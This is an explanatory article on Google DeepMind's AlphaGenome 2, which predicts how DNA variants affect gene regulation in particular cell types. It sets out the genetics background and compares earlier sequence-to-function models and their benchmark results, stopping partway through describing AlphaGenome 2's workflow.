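# AlphaGenome 2: Predicting What DNA Variants Do in Particular Cell Types

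## Why the effect of a DNA variant depends on the cell

AlphaGenome 2 is a neural network that predicts from DNA sequence how a chosen type of cell regulates its genes. Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI research company, released it on 11 November 2026. The company's announcement, *AlphaGenome 2* (Gayoso, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026), presents it as a way to connect single-cell biology, which measures cells one at a time, with human genetics, which studies how people's DNA differs.

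The model takes in a stretch of DNA one million letters long, a species (human or mouse) and a condition, which is the tissue, cell line, cell type or cell state that the prediction is for. It predicts laboratory measurements along that DNA, including how active each gene is, how open the DNA is to regulatory proteins, and how the cell cuts and joins its RNA (Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues, *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states*). Researchers can estimate what changing one letter would do in that kind of cell by running the model with and without the change. Its 2025 predecessor, AlphaGenome 1, could also do this, but mostly for whole tissues and laboratory-grown cell lines.

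A variant is a difference in DNA sequence between people, usually a single changed letter. Studies of disease have found hundreds of thousands of variants, but for most of them nobody knows which gene they affect or in which cells.

### How cells with the same DNA come to differ

Nearly every cell in a body carries the same DNA, about three billion pairs of letters. Europa Press' *Google presenta AlphaGenome 2, un modelo que predice el impacto del ADN* (2026) repeats Google's example of a heart muscle cell and an immune cell fighting an infection, which do different work because they have different genes switched on. A gene is a stretch of DNA that the cell copies into RNA, and in many genes the RNA then carries the instructions for a protein. The amount of RNA that a cell makes from a gene is the gene's expression. Kohli and Avsec (2026), in *AlphaGenome Atlas*, say that 2% of the genome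 codes for proteins and that scientists have only limited knowledge of the other 98%. The sequences that control the genes lie somewhere in that non-coding DNA.

Cells control gene activity through transcription factors, proteins that attach to short DNA sequences and help or hinder the copying of a gene. Many attach at the promoter, the sequence at the start of a gene where the copying machinery assembles. Others attach at enhancers, stretches of non-coding DNA that can raise a gene's activity from hundreds of thousands of letters away. Folds in the chromosome can bring an enhancer close to the promoter it acts on.

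A variant can matter in one cell type and not in another in large part because different cell types make different transcription factors. For example, a variant in an enhancer might disrupt the sequence that one factor binds. In cells that make the factor, this weakens the enhancer and lowers the expression of the gene it controls, but the variant doesn't have this effect in cells that don't make the factor.

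The way DNA is packaged also matters. DNA winds around proteins called histones, and transcription factors have trouble reaching it where the winding is tight. Chromatin accessibility is how open a stretch of DNA is to them. Laboratories measure it with enzymes that reach open DNA far more easily than closed DNA, most commonly in a test called ATAC-seq. Cells also attach chemical marks to the histones and to the DNA itself. In DNA methylation, the mark is a small chemical group on the letter C, usually where a G follows it. Genes with heavily methylated promoters tend to be silent. The pattern of open, closed and marked DNA differs between cell types.

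In *An encyclopedia of human enhancer–gene regulatory interactions*, Gschwind, Mualim and colleagues (2026) predicted enhancers and the genes they act on in 1,458 samples from 369 cell types and tissues. An average sample had about 40,000 active enhancers of about 660 letters each, which together covered 0.89% of the genome. These enhancers had about 63,000 links to genes, since one enhancer can act on several. The researchers inferred these counts from accessibility measurements using a statistical model, so the exact figures depend on the cut-off they chose. If only about a hundredth of the genome works as an enhancer in any one kind of cell, a variant can easily sit in an active enhancer in one cell type and in inactive DNA in another.

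Variants can also act after the gene is copied into RNA. The cell cuts pieces out of the RNA and joins the rest, a process called splicing, and it uses short patterns in the sequence to find where to cut. Google DeepMind (2026) described a variant in *DNM1*, a gene strongly linked to a severe form of epilepsy, that creates a false splice site and makes the protein too long. Researchers at the Broad Institute and their colleagues found the variant with the help of AlphaGenome predictions while searching for the cause of unsolved rare diseases, and laboratory screens confirmed its effect.

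### From a disease to a stretch of DNA

For common diseases, the search usually starts with people rather than cells. In a genome-wide association study, or GWAS, researchers determine which DNA letters each participant carries at many variable positions. At each position, they test whether one letter is more common among people with the disease than among those without it. For a trait such as height or cholesterol level, they test whether carriers of one letter have higher values on average. *The NHGRI-EBI GWAS Catalog* describes a public database with more than 625,000 leading associations from close to 7,000 publications on over 15,000 traits. GWAS Catalog's *Changes to associations tsv download file* (2025) later reported that the total had passed one million.

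An association between a variant and a disease identifies a region of the genome, but does not establish which variant in that region is responsible. Parents pass on chromosomes in long blocks, so nearby variants tend to be inherited together, a pattern called linkage disequilibrium. If almost everyone who has the rarer letter at one variant also has the rarer letter at its neighbour, and the first raises the risk of a disease, both rarer letters will be more common among patients, by nearly the same margin. The variant with the strongest statistical signal may therefore rank first only by chance. Researchers can use fine-mapping to calculate the probability that each variant in the block is the causal one. But when two variants always occur together, fine-mapping cannot distinguish them without outside information, so each gets half the probability.

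Most of the candidates lie outside protein-coding sequence. *Functional Annotation of GWAS Loci Using Public Transcriptome and Epigenome Datasets* reports that well under 5% of significant disease-associated variants are inside coding sequence, and *GWAS SVatalog* cites an older count, by Maurano and colleagues, of 93% of loci in non-coding regions. Chance explains part of this. If coding sequence is 1.5% of the genome, only 1.5% of randomly scattered hits would land in it. But most of the non-coding hits cannot be explained as neighbours of damaging variants inside genes, because the vast majority of GWAS associations are not in linkage disequilibrium with any protein-coding stretch, according to *Trans-eQTL hotspots shape complex traits by modulating cellular states*. Changes in gene regulation are the most likely remaining explanation.

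One such region has led to a treatment. Felici, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales*, recount how a GWAS identified *BCL11A* as a gene that holds down fetal haemoglobin, the form of the oxygen-carrying protein that babies have before birth. More fetal haemoglobin helps people with sickle cell disease, and the finding eventually led to Casgevy, the first approved medicine based on gene editing. Casgevy cuts an enhancer that drives *BCL11A* in the precursors of red blood cells but leaves the gene itself intact, so other cells that need it can still use it. Designing such a treatment requires knowing the gene, the enhancer and the cell type, and a GWAS by itself provides none of these.

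### Measuring a variant's effect across many people

The most direct way to connect a variant with a gene is to measure the gene's expression in many people and see whether it follows the variant. Everyone has two copies of each chromosome (the sex chromosomes aside), so a person carries zero, one or two copies of a given letter. *Lessons From Transcriptome Analysis of Autoimmune Diseases* describes the standard method, which fits a straight line through the data:

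expression = *a* + *b* × (number of copies)

If *b* differs from zero by more than chance would explain, the variant is an expression quantitative trait locus, or eQTL, for that gene. For example, suppose people with no copies of a G average 10 units of expression, those with one copy average 12, and those with two average 14. Then *b* is 2, and its positive sign means that G is associated with higher expression. If G also raises the risk of a disease, higher expression of the gene is a candidate cause, and lowering it is a candidate treatment.

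Researchers have compiled eQTLs for nearly every gene across dozens of tissues, but these catalogues explain less about disease than geneticists had hoped. *Expanded Chromatin Accessibility Mapping Explains Genetic Variation Associated with Complex Traits* reports that GWAS signals coincide with differences in gene expression at only about 40 to 60% of the loci examined.

One possible reason is that most of the catalogues rely on bulk measurements, for which a laboratory grinds up a piece of tissue and measures the RNA of all its cells together. If a variant acts only in a cell type that makes up 5% of the tissue, the other 95% dilutes the effect. Single-cell sequencing avoids this by counting the RNA molecules in each cell separately, and a related method measures chromatin accessibility cell by cell. But the counts from one cell are sparse, with zeros for many active genes. Analysts therefore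 often add up the counts from all cells of one type. The sum, called a pseudobulk, resembles a bulk measurement of a pure sample of that type.

There is good evidence that the dilution is real. *Federated single cell QTL meta analysis reveals novel disease mechanisms* (2026) combined 12 single-cell datasets from the blood of 2,032 people to find eQTLs in six types of immune cell. A bulk study of 43,301 blood samples, about twenty times as many, had missed 42% of these eQTLs. The missed eQTLs overlapped more strongly with disease loci than the rest did, so bulk catalogues seem to be least complete for the eQTLs most useful to medicine.

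A variant's effect depends on the condition of the cell as well as its type. *eQTL Studies*, a review, describes an experiment in which researchers exposed blood cells from 120 people to three pathogens and measured gene expression before exposure and 3 and 24 hours after. The effects of variants changed with the pathogen, and the eQTLs that overlapped most with GWAS signals came from the exposed cells. Measuring only unexposed cells would have missed some of these eQTLs.

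It is harder to say how common such specific effects are. The review also covers OneK1K, a cohort of 982 donors and 1.27 million blood cells in which researchers found 26,597 eQTLs near the genes they affect, most of them specific to a cell type. In an abstract for the 2026 GeneMappers genetics meeting, researchers reported 243,273 variants associated with chromatin accessibility in 28 types of immune cell, 60% of them cell-type-specific. The cells came from 1,042 donors to TenK10K, a large Australian single-cell project. These figures need some caution. In the pathogen experiment, researchers found more eQTLs in the more abundant cell types because more cells give better measurements, so an effect detected in a common cell type but not in a rare one may be present in both.

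### Why atlases of cells do not settle the matter

Projects such as the Human Cell Atlas have profiled many millions of cells from all over the body, but Gayoso and colleagues point out that these atlases typically include too few donors to find eQTLs. All the cells of one person carry the same variants, so profiling 100,000 cells from one donor gives a more precise estimate of that donor's expression but still adds only one data point to the line that the eQTL method fits. If a letter makes up 10% of the copies in a population, about 19% of people carry it at least once. An atlas with ten donors would therefore include about two carriers, which is too few to estimate the line's slope reliably.

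Cohorts of a thousand or more donors solve that problem for common variants, but other problems remain. Linkage disequilibrium makes it hard to tell which variant is responsible in an eQTL study, as it does in a GWAS, because both rely on the combinations of variants that people happen to inherit. Rare variants are still too rare to study individually. If a variant is present in one in a thousand copies of the genome, a cohort of 1,000 people contains about two copies of it. Researchers can test the rare variants around a gene as a group, but a positive result does not show which one is responsible. The cohorts also cover few tissues. Blood is easy to draw from a thousand volunteers, but nobody samples living brain or pancreas on that scale, and these are obvious places to look for the causes of Alzheimer's disease and diabetes.

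Experiments can get around linkage disequilibrium because the experimenter decides which letters to change. In a massively parallel reporter assay, researchers build thousands of short DNA sequences, attach each to a gene whose output is easy to measure, and put them into cells. They can then compare two versions of an enhancer that differ in one letter to see what that letter does. But the sequence sits on a separate ring of DNA, or wherever a virus has inserted it into a chromosome, without its usual packaging and far from the gene it normally controls. The assay can therefore show that a letter changes the strength of an enhancer, but not whether the enhancer is active in its natural place or which gene it acts on there.

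Editing tools based on CRISPR, a system that can find a chosen DNA sequence inside a living cell, let researchers test DNA in its natural place in the genome. They can change a letter, delete an enhancer, or silence it and see which genes lose expression. But this work is limited in scale. Gschwind and colleagues combined the results of several such studies, which gave 10,356 tested pairs of an element and a gene, all in K562, a line of leukaemia cells that grows well in the laboratory. In 471 pairs, disrupting the element lowered the gene's expression. Nearly all of these tests silenced a whole element, so they reveal little about the effect of any single letter inside it, and most had the power to detect only drops of more than 15 to 25%. To test their predictions further, the researchers gathered data from five cell lines, including K562, with 190 positive pairs. This is a small sample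 compared with 369 cell types and tissues, each with tens of thousands of active enhancers.

### Scoring a variant with a model

Researchers try to fill the gaps by calculation, using sequence-to-function models. *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) defines these as models that learn to predict laboratory measurements of regulatory activity from DNA sequence. "Function" here means properties such as accessibility or expression, not health or survival. The network receives the DNA as numbers, typically four for each letter (a one and three zeros), and returns predicted tracks. Each track holds the values of one experiment along the genome. During training, an algorithm compares the predicted tracks with measured ones and adjusts the network to reduce the difference.

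A sequence-to-function model can be trained on data from few donors because it learns mainly by comparing different places in one genome, whereas an eQTL study compares people at one place. In a given cell type, thousands of stretches of the genome are open and many more are closed. If a pattern of letters keeps turning up in the open stretches, the model can learn to associate it with openness in that cell type. A single-cell atlas with a handful of donors has plenty of such examples, so it is useful for predicting the effects of variants even though it is nearly useless for finding eQTLs.

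AlphaGenome 2 also represents the cell type, using an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for a condition and that the network learns during training. Users of earlier models commonly got predictions for a new dataset by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on the new data.

With a trained model, scoring a variant takes two predictions and a comparison. The researcher gives the model the DNA with the reference letter, the one in the standard human genome sequence, and records the prediction. Then the researcher swaps in the altered letter, leaves everything else as it was, and runs the model again. Google DeepMind's *Access AlphaGenome on Hugging Face* supplies code that does this for AlphaGenome 1. For expression, a common measure of the difference is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio:

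score = log₂(prediction with altered letter ÷ prediction with reference letter)

On this scale a doubling gives +1, a halving gives −1 and no change gives 0, whatever level the gene started from.

The same variant can have different scores in different cell types. Suppose that for one type of immune cell, the model predicts an expression of 40 with the reference letter and 60 with the altered one. The ratio is 1.5 and the score is about 0.58. For a liver cell, the model predicts 40 with either letter, so the score is 0. A researcher looking for the cells through which the variant acts would start with the immune cell. Now suppose that one in twenty cells in a tissue is of this immune type and the rest respond like the liver cell. The variant raises the tissue's average expression from 40 to 41, for a score of about 0.04. Noise in a bulk measurement could easily hide such a small change.

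The same procedure works for variants in linkage disequilibrium. If two variants always occur together in real people, neither a GWAS nor an eQTL study can separate their effects, but the researcher can still change one letter and leave the other alone. If the model predicts 60 for the first change and 40 for the second, the first is the better candidate. The model can also score rare variants, and even ones that no living person has, because its predictions don't require data from carriers. These uses all depend on accurate predictions. A network that has learned from differences between places in the genome may not correctly predict the effect of changing a single letter, and Nagai and colleagues warn that models that do well on unseen stretches of DNA can still be inconsistent when predicting the effect of a genetic change or when applied to a different kind of cell.

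## Earlier DNA sequence models and why they blur related cell types

The first neural networks for regulatory DNA, such as DeepSEA and Basset, predicted whether an experiment would find activity in a short stretch of DNA. Later models predict how strong the signal is along the sequence, and Nagai and colleagues report that this change substantially improved predictions for single-letter variants. Enformer, which DeepMind and its sister company Calico published in 2021, takes in about 200,000 letters and predicts one value for every 128. Calico's successor to Enformer, Borzoi, takes in about 500,000 letters and predicts one value for every 32. Borzoi also predicts RNA-seq coverage, the amount of RNA that matches each part of the genome. Users can add up this coverage over a gene to get its expression.

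### AlphaGenome 1

Before AlphaGenome 1, developers had to choose between a long input and fine detail. SpliceAI, a model of splicing, makes a prediction for each DNA letter, but models of its kind take in 10,000 letters or fewer and so miss distant enhancers. Enformer and Borzoi take in far more, but each of their predicted values covers 32 or 128 letters, which is too coarse to locate a splice site to the exact letter. AlphaGenome 1 combines a million-letter input with single-letter output, as Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*.

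The input is 1,048,576 letters of DNA and a species, human or mouse. A window of this size covers most known distances between enhancers and their genes. Of 471 enhancer–gene pairs confirmed by experiments, 465 lie within a million letters of each other, according to the team's June 2025 preprint, *AlphaGenome*, by Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues.

The network first passes the DNA through an encoder, whose convolutional layers detect short patterns, such as the sequences that transcription factors bind. The encoder also shortens the input in steps until each position represents 128 letters, leaving 8,192 positions. A transformer then combines information across all positions, so a pattern in an enhancer can affect the prediction for a promoter hundreds of thousands of letters away. Shortening the input first reduces the number of pairs to compare from about a trillion to about 67 million.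 A decoder then expands the result back to single letters, at each step adding the detail that the encoder had at that resolution. This design is called a U-Net because the resolution goes down and then up again. To train the network, the developers cut each window into eight pieces of about 131,000 letters and processed each piece on a separate chip. The chips exchanged information in the transformer layers.

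From the result, the model computes all its tracks at once, 5,930 for human DNA or 1,128 for mouse DNA:

| Output | What it measures | Human tracks | Mouse tracks | Letters per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNA-seq | RNA matching each position | 667 | 173 | 1 |
| CAGE | Where RNA copies begin | 546 | 188 | 1 |
| PRO-cap | Where newly made RNA begins | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| DNase-seq | Chromatin accessibility | 305 | 67 | 1 |
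| ATAC-seq | Chromatin accessibility | 167 | 18 | 1 |
| Splice sites | Where the cell can cut RNA | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Splice site usage | How often it cuts there | 734 | 180 | 1 |
| Splice junctions | Which cut ends it joins | 734 | 180 | 1 |
| Histone marks | Chemical marks on histones | 1,116 | 183 | 128 |
| Factor binding | Where transcription factors attach | 1,617 | 127 | 128 |
| Contact maps | Which stretches of DNA touch | 28 | 8 | 2,048 |

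Google DeepMind trained the model in two stages. In the first, networks learned to reproduce laboratory measurements. Some trained on three quarters of the genome, so the team could test them on the remaining quarter. Others trained on the whole genome and became "teachers" for the second stage, distillation, in which a single "student" network learned to reproduce the teachers' combined predictions. *Dark DNA Unveiled*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports 64 pretrained networks.

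During distillation, the developers randomly mutated the DNA sequences they gave the student. No laboratory had measured these altered sequences, so the student was trained on the teachers' predictions for them. This exposed it to changes that don't occur in the reference genome. Averaging many teachers also cancels some of their individual errors. The trained student scores a variant in under a second on one Nvidia H100 chip, which takes much less compute than running dozens of networks.

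The developers compared AlphaGenome 1 with the strongest outside model for each task. AlphaGenome 1 did better on 22 of 24 tests of predicting tracks in unseen DNA, and it matched or beat the other model on 25 of 26 tests of predicting variant effects (24 in the preprint). The variant tests cover expression, splicing, accessibility, transcription factor binding and links between enhancers and genes. AlphaGenome 1 was 25.5% better than Borzoi, in relative terms, at predicting whether an eQTL raises or lowers expression. It was 8% better than ChromBPNet, which specialises in accessibility, at predicting whether a variant raises or lowers accessibility.

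The model also reproduced some known disease mechanisms. In some patients with an aggressive leukaemia, a few extra DNA letters near the gene *TAL1* switch it on. For one such insertion, 7,500 letters from the gene, the model predicted higher *TAL1* expression in blood cell precursors. When the researchers changed the letters one at a time in the model's input, the ones that affected the prediction matched the sequence that a transcription factor called MYB binds, in agreement with earlier laboratory work. The model also correctly predicted that deleting four letters in the gene *DLG1* makes tibial artery cells leave a section out of the gene's RNA.

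The win count is a poor measure of how accurate the predictions are in absolute terms. The researchers compared predicted and observed effects for 17,675 eQTLs from GTEx, a project that measured gene expression in dozens of tissues from many donors. The rank correlation was 0.50, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. When they compared only the size of each effect, the correlation fell to 0.10. The model was therefore useful for predicting whether a variant raises or lowers expression, but it had little ability to tell large effects from small ones. It did better on accessibility in a test on a single cell line, where the corresponding figures were 0.74 and 0.45, though these were ordinary rather than rank correlations.

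In Scientific American's *Google DeepMind unleashes new AI to investigate DNA's 'dark matter'*, David Kelley of Calico, who had worked with the team on an earlier model, described AlphaGenome 1 as "incremental but real progress." He considered its long input a major engineering breakthrough.

### Why a fixed list of tracks separates related cells poorly

AlphaGenome 1 achieved a 17.4% relative improvement over Borzoi in predicting how a gene's expression differs between cell types. But Avsec and colleagues wrote in the preprint that these differences remained challenging to capture, even though the model predicted overall expression well.

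Earlier models blur related cell types partly because their training data were all bulk measurements. The data came from large public projects, which Google DeepMind lists as ENCODE, GTEx, 4D Nucleome and FANTOM5. A model trained on a bulk track of spleen, for example, can learn what the tissue does as a whole, but not how one kind of T cell in it differs from another.

A further difficulty is that all the tracks share one representation of the DNA. For each position, AlphaGenome 1 computes a list of numbers, *h*, which describes the patterns there and in the surrounding sequence. Apart from splice junctions and contact maps, which involve pairs of positions, it gets each track by multiplying these numbers by the track's own weights, *w*, and adding up the products. Leaving aside any final rescaling, the predictions for cell types A and B at one position are:

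prediction for A = *w*<sub>A</sub> · *h*

prediction for B = *w*<sub>B</sub> · *h*

predicted difference = (*w*<sub>A</sub> − *w*<sub>B</sub>) · *h*

The cell type affects only the final weights, not *h*. If a variant changes *h* to *h*′, the predicted effect is *w*<sub>A</sub> · (*h*′ − *h*) in A and *w*<sub>B</sub> · (*h*′ − *h*) in B. When two cell types have similar weights, as related ones tend to, the model predicts almost the same effect in both.

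With this arithmetic, a model could still make good predictions for related cells if *h* included a number for every pattern that only one of the two cell types uses, because the weights could then tell them apart. But the same *h* has to serve thousands of other tracks. Gayoso and colleagues wrote in their announcement of AlphaGenome 2 that predicting everything in parallel had spread the first model's capacity thin and made subtle differences between similar cell types hard to capture.

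Training also gives a network little reason to learn those differences, because most of the signal is common to all cells. Every cell needs the genes for making proteins and producing energy, and most genes that are silent in one kind of T cell are silent in the next. Suppose that three genes have the following expression in two related cell types, and that a model predicts the average of the two for both:

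| Gene | Cell type A | Cell type B | Prediction for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 50 | 52 | 51 |
| 3 | 200 | 195 | 197.5 |

Across the three genes, the prediction has a correlation of more than 0.9999 with the measurements in either cell type, yet it contains no information about how A differs from B. About 99.96% of the variation among the six measured values is between genes, and only 0.04% is between the cell types. A perfect model would therefore barely improve the correlation or reduce the training error. Nagai and colleagues describe the same problem in real models, where shared signals can dominate the training error. They mention partial remedies, such as further training on selected data or giving more weight to examples that the model gets wrong, but no general solution.

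For this reason, researchers often report two correlations. The correlation across genes measures whether the model ranks and spaces the genes correctly within one cell type. For the correlation across cell types, researchers take the predictions and measurements separately, subtract each gene's average over all the cell types, and correlate what is left. In the example, the measurements become −0.5 and +0.5 for gene 1, −1 and +1 for gene 2, and +2.5 and −2.5 for gene 3. The predictions all become zero, so no correlation can be calculated.

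Aksu and Vingron (2026) report in *Context-aware sequence-to-function model of human gene regulation* that Borzoi reached a correlation of 0.87 across genes in parts of the genome it had not trained on, but 0.47 after they subtracted the gene averages, which corresponds to about a fifth of the variation between cell types. They also showed how well a prediction can do without any information about the cell. To predict chromatin accessibility in human embryonic stem cells, they took the average accessibility at each place in the genome over the cell types in their training data. This average had a correlation of 0.846 with the real measurements. Many models do worse than that, and their best model, which used RNA measurements from the stem cells themselves, reached only 0.875.

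### Training on single cells

Training on purer samples is one way to reduce the blur. Michielsen, Reinders and Mahfouz (2024), in *Predicting cell population-specific gene expression from genomic sequence*, used single-cell RNA data to train models for particular cell populations. These outperformed models trained for whole tissues, especially where a population's expression differed from that of its tissue. *Predicting cell type-specific coverage profiles from DNA sequence* describes a similar approach, which extends Borzoi with single-cell data from three atlases, with counts summed by cell type before training. Two of the atlases cover many human or mouse organs, and the third covers the adult brain.

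*Decoding sequence determinants of gene expression in diverse cellular and disease states* describes Decima, which uses single-cell data on a larger scale, having been trained on RNA from over 22 million cells. Decima predicts a gene's expression from the DNA around it, by cell type and by condition, including disease. It can do this for genes that were not in its training data.

These models combine the cells of a type before predicting, but a cell type can contain a range of states. Blood precursors, for example, turn into red cells gradually. An earlier model called seq2cells, built on Enformer, gives every cell its own output track to preserve this detail. The number of weights therefore grows with the number of cells, which makes training impractical for large datasets, and the model can't use the similarity between neighbouring cells.

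Hingerl, Martens and colleagues (2025) got around this problem with their model, *scooby*. It takes the list of numbers that Borzoi computes for each stretch of DNA and passes it to a small decoder, along with an embedding, a second list of numbers that describes one cell. A separate program produces the embeddings, giving similar ones to cells with similar RNA and accessibility. Because the decoder receives the cell's description as an input, it can serve any number of cells. The researchers also adapted Borzoi to the new data by training small additional matrices in its layers while leaving its original weights unchanged. This form of fine-tuning, known as low-rank adaptation, takes little computation. Training on 63,683 bone marrow cells took two days on eight graphics chips.

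To test scooby, the researchers added up its predictions by cell type and compared them with measurements for genes outside the training data. They also retrained seq2cells on the same bone marrow cells. Scooby's correlation was 0.87 across genes and 0.55 across cell types, compared with 0.77 and 0.43 for seq2cells. Scooby clearly improved on seq2cells but not on Borzoi, which had already reached 0.86 across genes on its own bulk data. For individual cells, the correlation between scooby's predicted RNA profiles and the measured ones was only 0.15, mainly because the counts from one cell are sparse. When the researchers averaged each cell's measurements with those of its 100 nearest neighbours, the correlation rose to 0.63.

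Hingerl and colleagues then changed parts of scooby to find out what had helped. Without the fine-tuning of Borzoi's layers, the correlation across cell types dropped to about 0.50. They also replaced the cell-specific decoder with an ordinary fixed list of outputs, one set for each cell type, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The full scooby matched this version or did slightly better. So the decoder let scooby make predictions for individual cells, but it did little to improve predictions of the differences between cell types.

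The decoder's main advantage is that it can make predictions for cells that were not in the training data. The researchers retrained scooby without any normoblasts, which are late-stage precursors of red blood cells. Given normoblast embeddings, the new model predicted the cells' expression with a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.81 for a model that had trained on them. This is a correlation across genes, so the signal that all blood cells share probably accounts for much of it. But the predictions were best when the model used normoblast embeddings, and next best when it used embeddings of closely related cell types. Hingerl and colleagues don't expect the method to work for cells very different from those in the training data.

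### Giving the model a description of the cell

A network that receives only DNA has to treat the state of the cell as fixed. Nagai and colleagues call the cell's context an unobserved confounder because it affects the measurement but is missing from the input. A conditional model also receives a description of the cell, based on transcription factor expression, chromatin accessibility or both. Developers have combined this description with the DNA in several ways.

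The simplest method is to append the description of the cell type to the features the network computes from the DNA. Murphy, Beardall and colleagues (2024) took this approach with Enformer Celltyping, presented in *Predicting cell type-specific epigenomic profiles accounting for distal genetic effects*, because existing models could predict only for the cell types they had trained on. ChromDragoNN and EpiGePT also do this, using transcription factor expression as the description. EPCOT instead supplies accessibility as an extra channel alongside the DNA letters, which is easy because both have a value at each position in the genome.

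Aksu and Vingron chose a different method for their own model, Corgi. It takes in 524,000 letters of DNA and the expression levels of the genes whose proteins regulate other genes, and it predicts 16 kinds of measurement. From the expression levels, a small network computes a scale and an offset for each feature of the DNA:

new feature = scale × old feature + offset

This is feature-wise linear modulation, or FiLM. Suppose a feature represents the binding sequence of a factor found only in red blood cell precursors. The scale can be large in those cells, so that the feature strongly influences later layers, and close to zero in a neuron, which effectively removes the feature even though the DNA is the same. Corgi applies this step at several points in the network, so the cell's description affects how the network processes the DNA and not just the final output.

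Aksu and Vingron found Corgi considerably more accurate than EpiGePT, with an average rank correlation of 0.43 against 0.22 over all the tracks and samples they compared. They also tested Corgi on new DNA, on new cell types and on both at once. Its correlation across genes was 0.87 on new DNA in familiar cell types and 0.86 when the cell types were new too. After they subtracted the gene averages, the same change lowered the correlation from 0.42 to 0.32. Corgi therefore lost much of what is specific to the new cell types, even though its correlation across genes barely fell.

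In cell types seen in training, Corgi did no better than Borzoi, which receives no description of the cell. The two were nearly identical on most tracks, and Borzoi was slightly ahead on gene expression, with 0.87 against 0.84 across genes and 0.47 against 0.42 after subtraction. The extra input did let Corgi make predictions for new cell types, which Borzoi cannot do.

*MUSS* (2026), from the Wellcome Sanger Institute and other groups, compares several of these approaches on four single-cell datasets. MUSS is itself a new conditional model. It uses AlphaGenome 1's encoder, unchanged, to represent genes and open stretches of DNA, then combines these representations according to which stretches are open in each cell. The table, whose columns are named after the datasets, gives correlations between predicted and measured expression summed within each cell type. The correlations are for genes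 held out of training, in cell types that were included.

| Model | Input besides DNA | PBMC10K | BMMC | Openproblem | Bone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borzoi | None | 0.560 | 0.539 | 0.613 | 0.487 |
| AlphaGenome 1 | None | 0.609 | 0.650 | 0.774 | 0.615 |
| scooby | Cell embedding | 0.533 | 0.655 | 0.709 | 0.655 |
| GET | Accessibility | 0.310 | 0.216 | 0.206 | 0.203 |
| EpiBERT | Accessibility | 0.491 | 0.549 | 0.595 | 0.475 |
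| MUSS | Accessibility | 0.684 | 0.748 | 0.755 | 0.683 |

AlphaGenome 1 outperformed scooby on two datasets, matched it on BMMC and did worse on Bone, so scooby's cell-specific decoder was not a reliable advantage. GET and EpiBERT also receive information about the cell, yet both did worse than AlphaGenome 1 on all four datasets. MUSS beat AlphaGenome 1 on three, though MUSS's own developers ran the comparison. Testing on unseen genes matters a great deal, because on genes in the training data even a simple linear regression reached a correlation of 0.97 on BMMC. GET's correlations on training genes were between 0.61 and 0.93.

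Another way to improve predictions is to train on the genomes of many people instead of one reference genome. The research organisation Biohub did this with VariantFormer. Its *Genomics research for all* says the training data paired whole genomes with 21,000 bulk RNA samples from 2,330 donors, covering 54 tissues and seven cell lines. From these data, the model can learn how combinations of variants act together and how a variant's effect depends on the tissue. But bulk samples still mix cell types. Nagai and colleagues also found that when other researchers fine-tuned existing models on personal genomes, predictions improved for the genes and people in the data but generalised poorly to other genes and populations. They attribute this to the pattern of human variation, since people differ from the reference genome at relatively few places and many of those differences tend to be inherited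 together (linkage disequilibrium).

### DNA language models

All the models described so far learn from laboratory measurements. DNA language models learn first from sequence alone, as text models learn from text. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, learned by predicting the next letter in genomes from across the tree of life. Nucleotide Transformer v3, from the company InstaDeep, learned first by filling in hidden letters, then also from laboratory tracks. This approach is attractive because genome sequences are plentiful and need no experiments beyond the sequencing. If evolution has kept a letter the same across many species, a model can learn to give it a high probability there, and a variant that makes the sequence much less probable may be harmful.

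This approach has worked well for proteins, but Nagai and colleagues explain why regulatory DNA is harder. A protein has to fold into a working shape, so evolution restricts which building blocks can occupy many of its positions. In regulatory DNA, evolution mostly preserves the level of activity, which many different sequences can produce. Regulatory DNA also has few letters that affect activity. If an enhancer of 1,000 letters has 50 that transcription factors recognise, a model that learns by guessing hidden letters spends 95% of its training there on letters with little effect on the gene. Language models trained on whole genomes often learn less informative representations of human regulatory regions than models trained on measurements.

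A more basic limit is that DNA sequence alone doesn't show which enhancers each cell type uses, because a person's cells share the same DNA. A language model can learn that a sequence is probably important, but it needs measurements from particular cells to learn which cell types it matters in. Developers add these measurements later, by fine-tuning the model or training a second model on its output. At that stage, bulk samples and shared signal cause the same problems as they did for Borzoi and AlphaGenome 1.

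### Why single-cell data or conditioning alone was not enough

Gayoso and colleagues concluded that neither single-cell training nor conditioning on its own had been shown to substantially improve cell-type specificity or variant-effect prediction over models such as Borzoi and AlphaGenome 1. They were describing competitors' work, but the competitors' own results mostly support this conclusion. The version of scooby with a fixed list of outputs did nearly as well as the full model, and Corgi was slightly behind Borzoi in the cell types where both could be tested. MUSS is a partial exception. It predicted expression better than AlphaGenome 1, but it needs accessibility measurements from the cells in question, and a model that predicts expression well may not predict how changing a single DNA letter affects it.

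Gayoso and colleagues add that weak specificity during training also limits predictions for new cells. If a network makes little use of the descriptions of the cell types it trained on, a description of an unfamiliar cell will not change its predictions much either. They therefore set out to improve the network's accuracy and widen its training data at the same time.

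## How AlphaGenome 2 predicts for one cell type at a time

AlphaGenome 1 computes thousands of tracks at once from one shared representation of the DNA. AlphaGenome 2 makes predictions for one condition at a time, and that condition affects almost every stage of the calculation. Its backbone is otherwise similar to AlphaGenome 1's, with an encoder, a transformer and a decoder.

### From a stretch of DNA to predictions

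Suppose a researcher wants to predict how the liver regulates *CYP2B6*, a gene for an enzyme that processes drugs. Google DeepMind's *Quick start* uses this gene as an example for AlphaGenome 1. The gene is active mainly in the liver and is about 27,000 letters long. The software takes a window of 1,048,576 letters from the reference genome, centred on the gene. The window includes about 511,000 letters on each side of the gene, so it should contain most of the enhancers that act on it. The researcher also specifies the species (human) and the condition (liver).

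Google DeepMind's *FAQs* lists three shorter windows, of 16,384, 131,072 and 524,288 letters, but recommends the full length for the best accuracy. In the shortest window, an enhancer more than about 8,000 letters from the centre is missing from the input, so it can't affect the prediction. Researchers can also supply their own sequence of the right length instead of taking one from the genome. But Google DeepMind trained the model only on human and mouse DNA and has not benchmarked it on other species, synthetic DNA or large structural variants.

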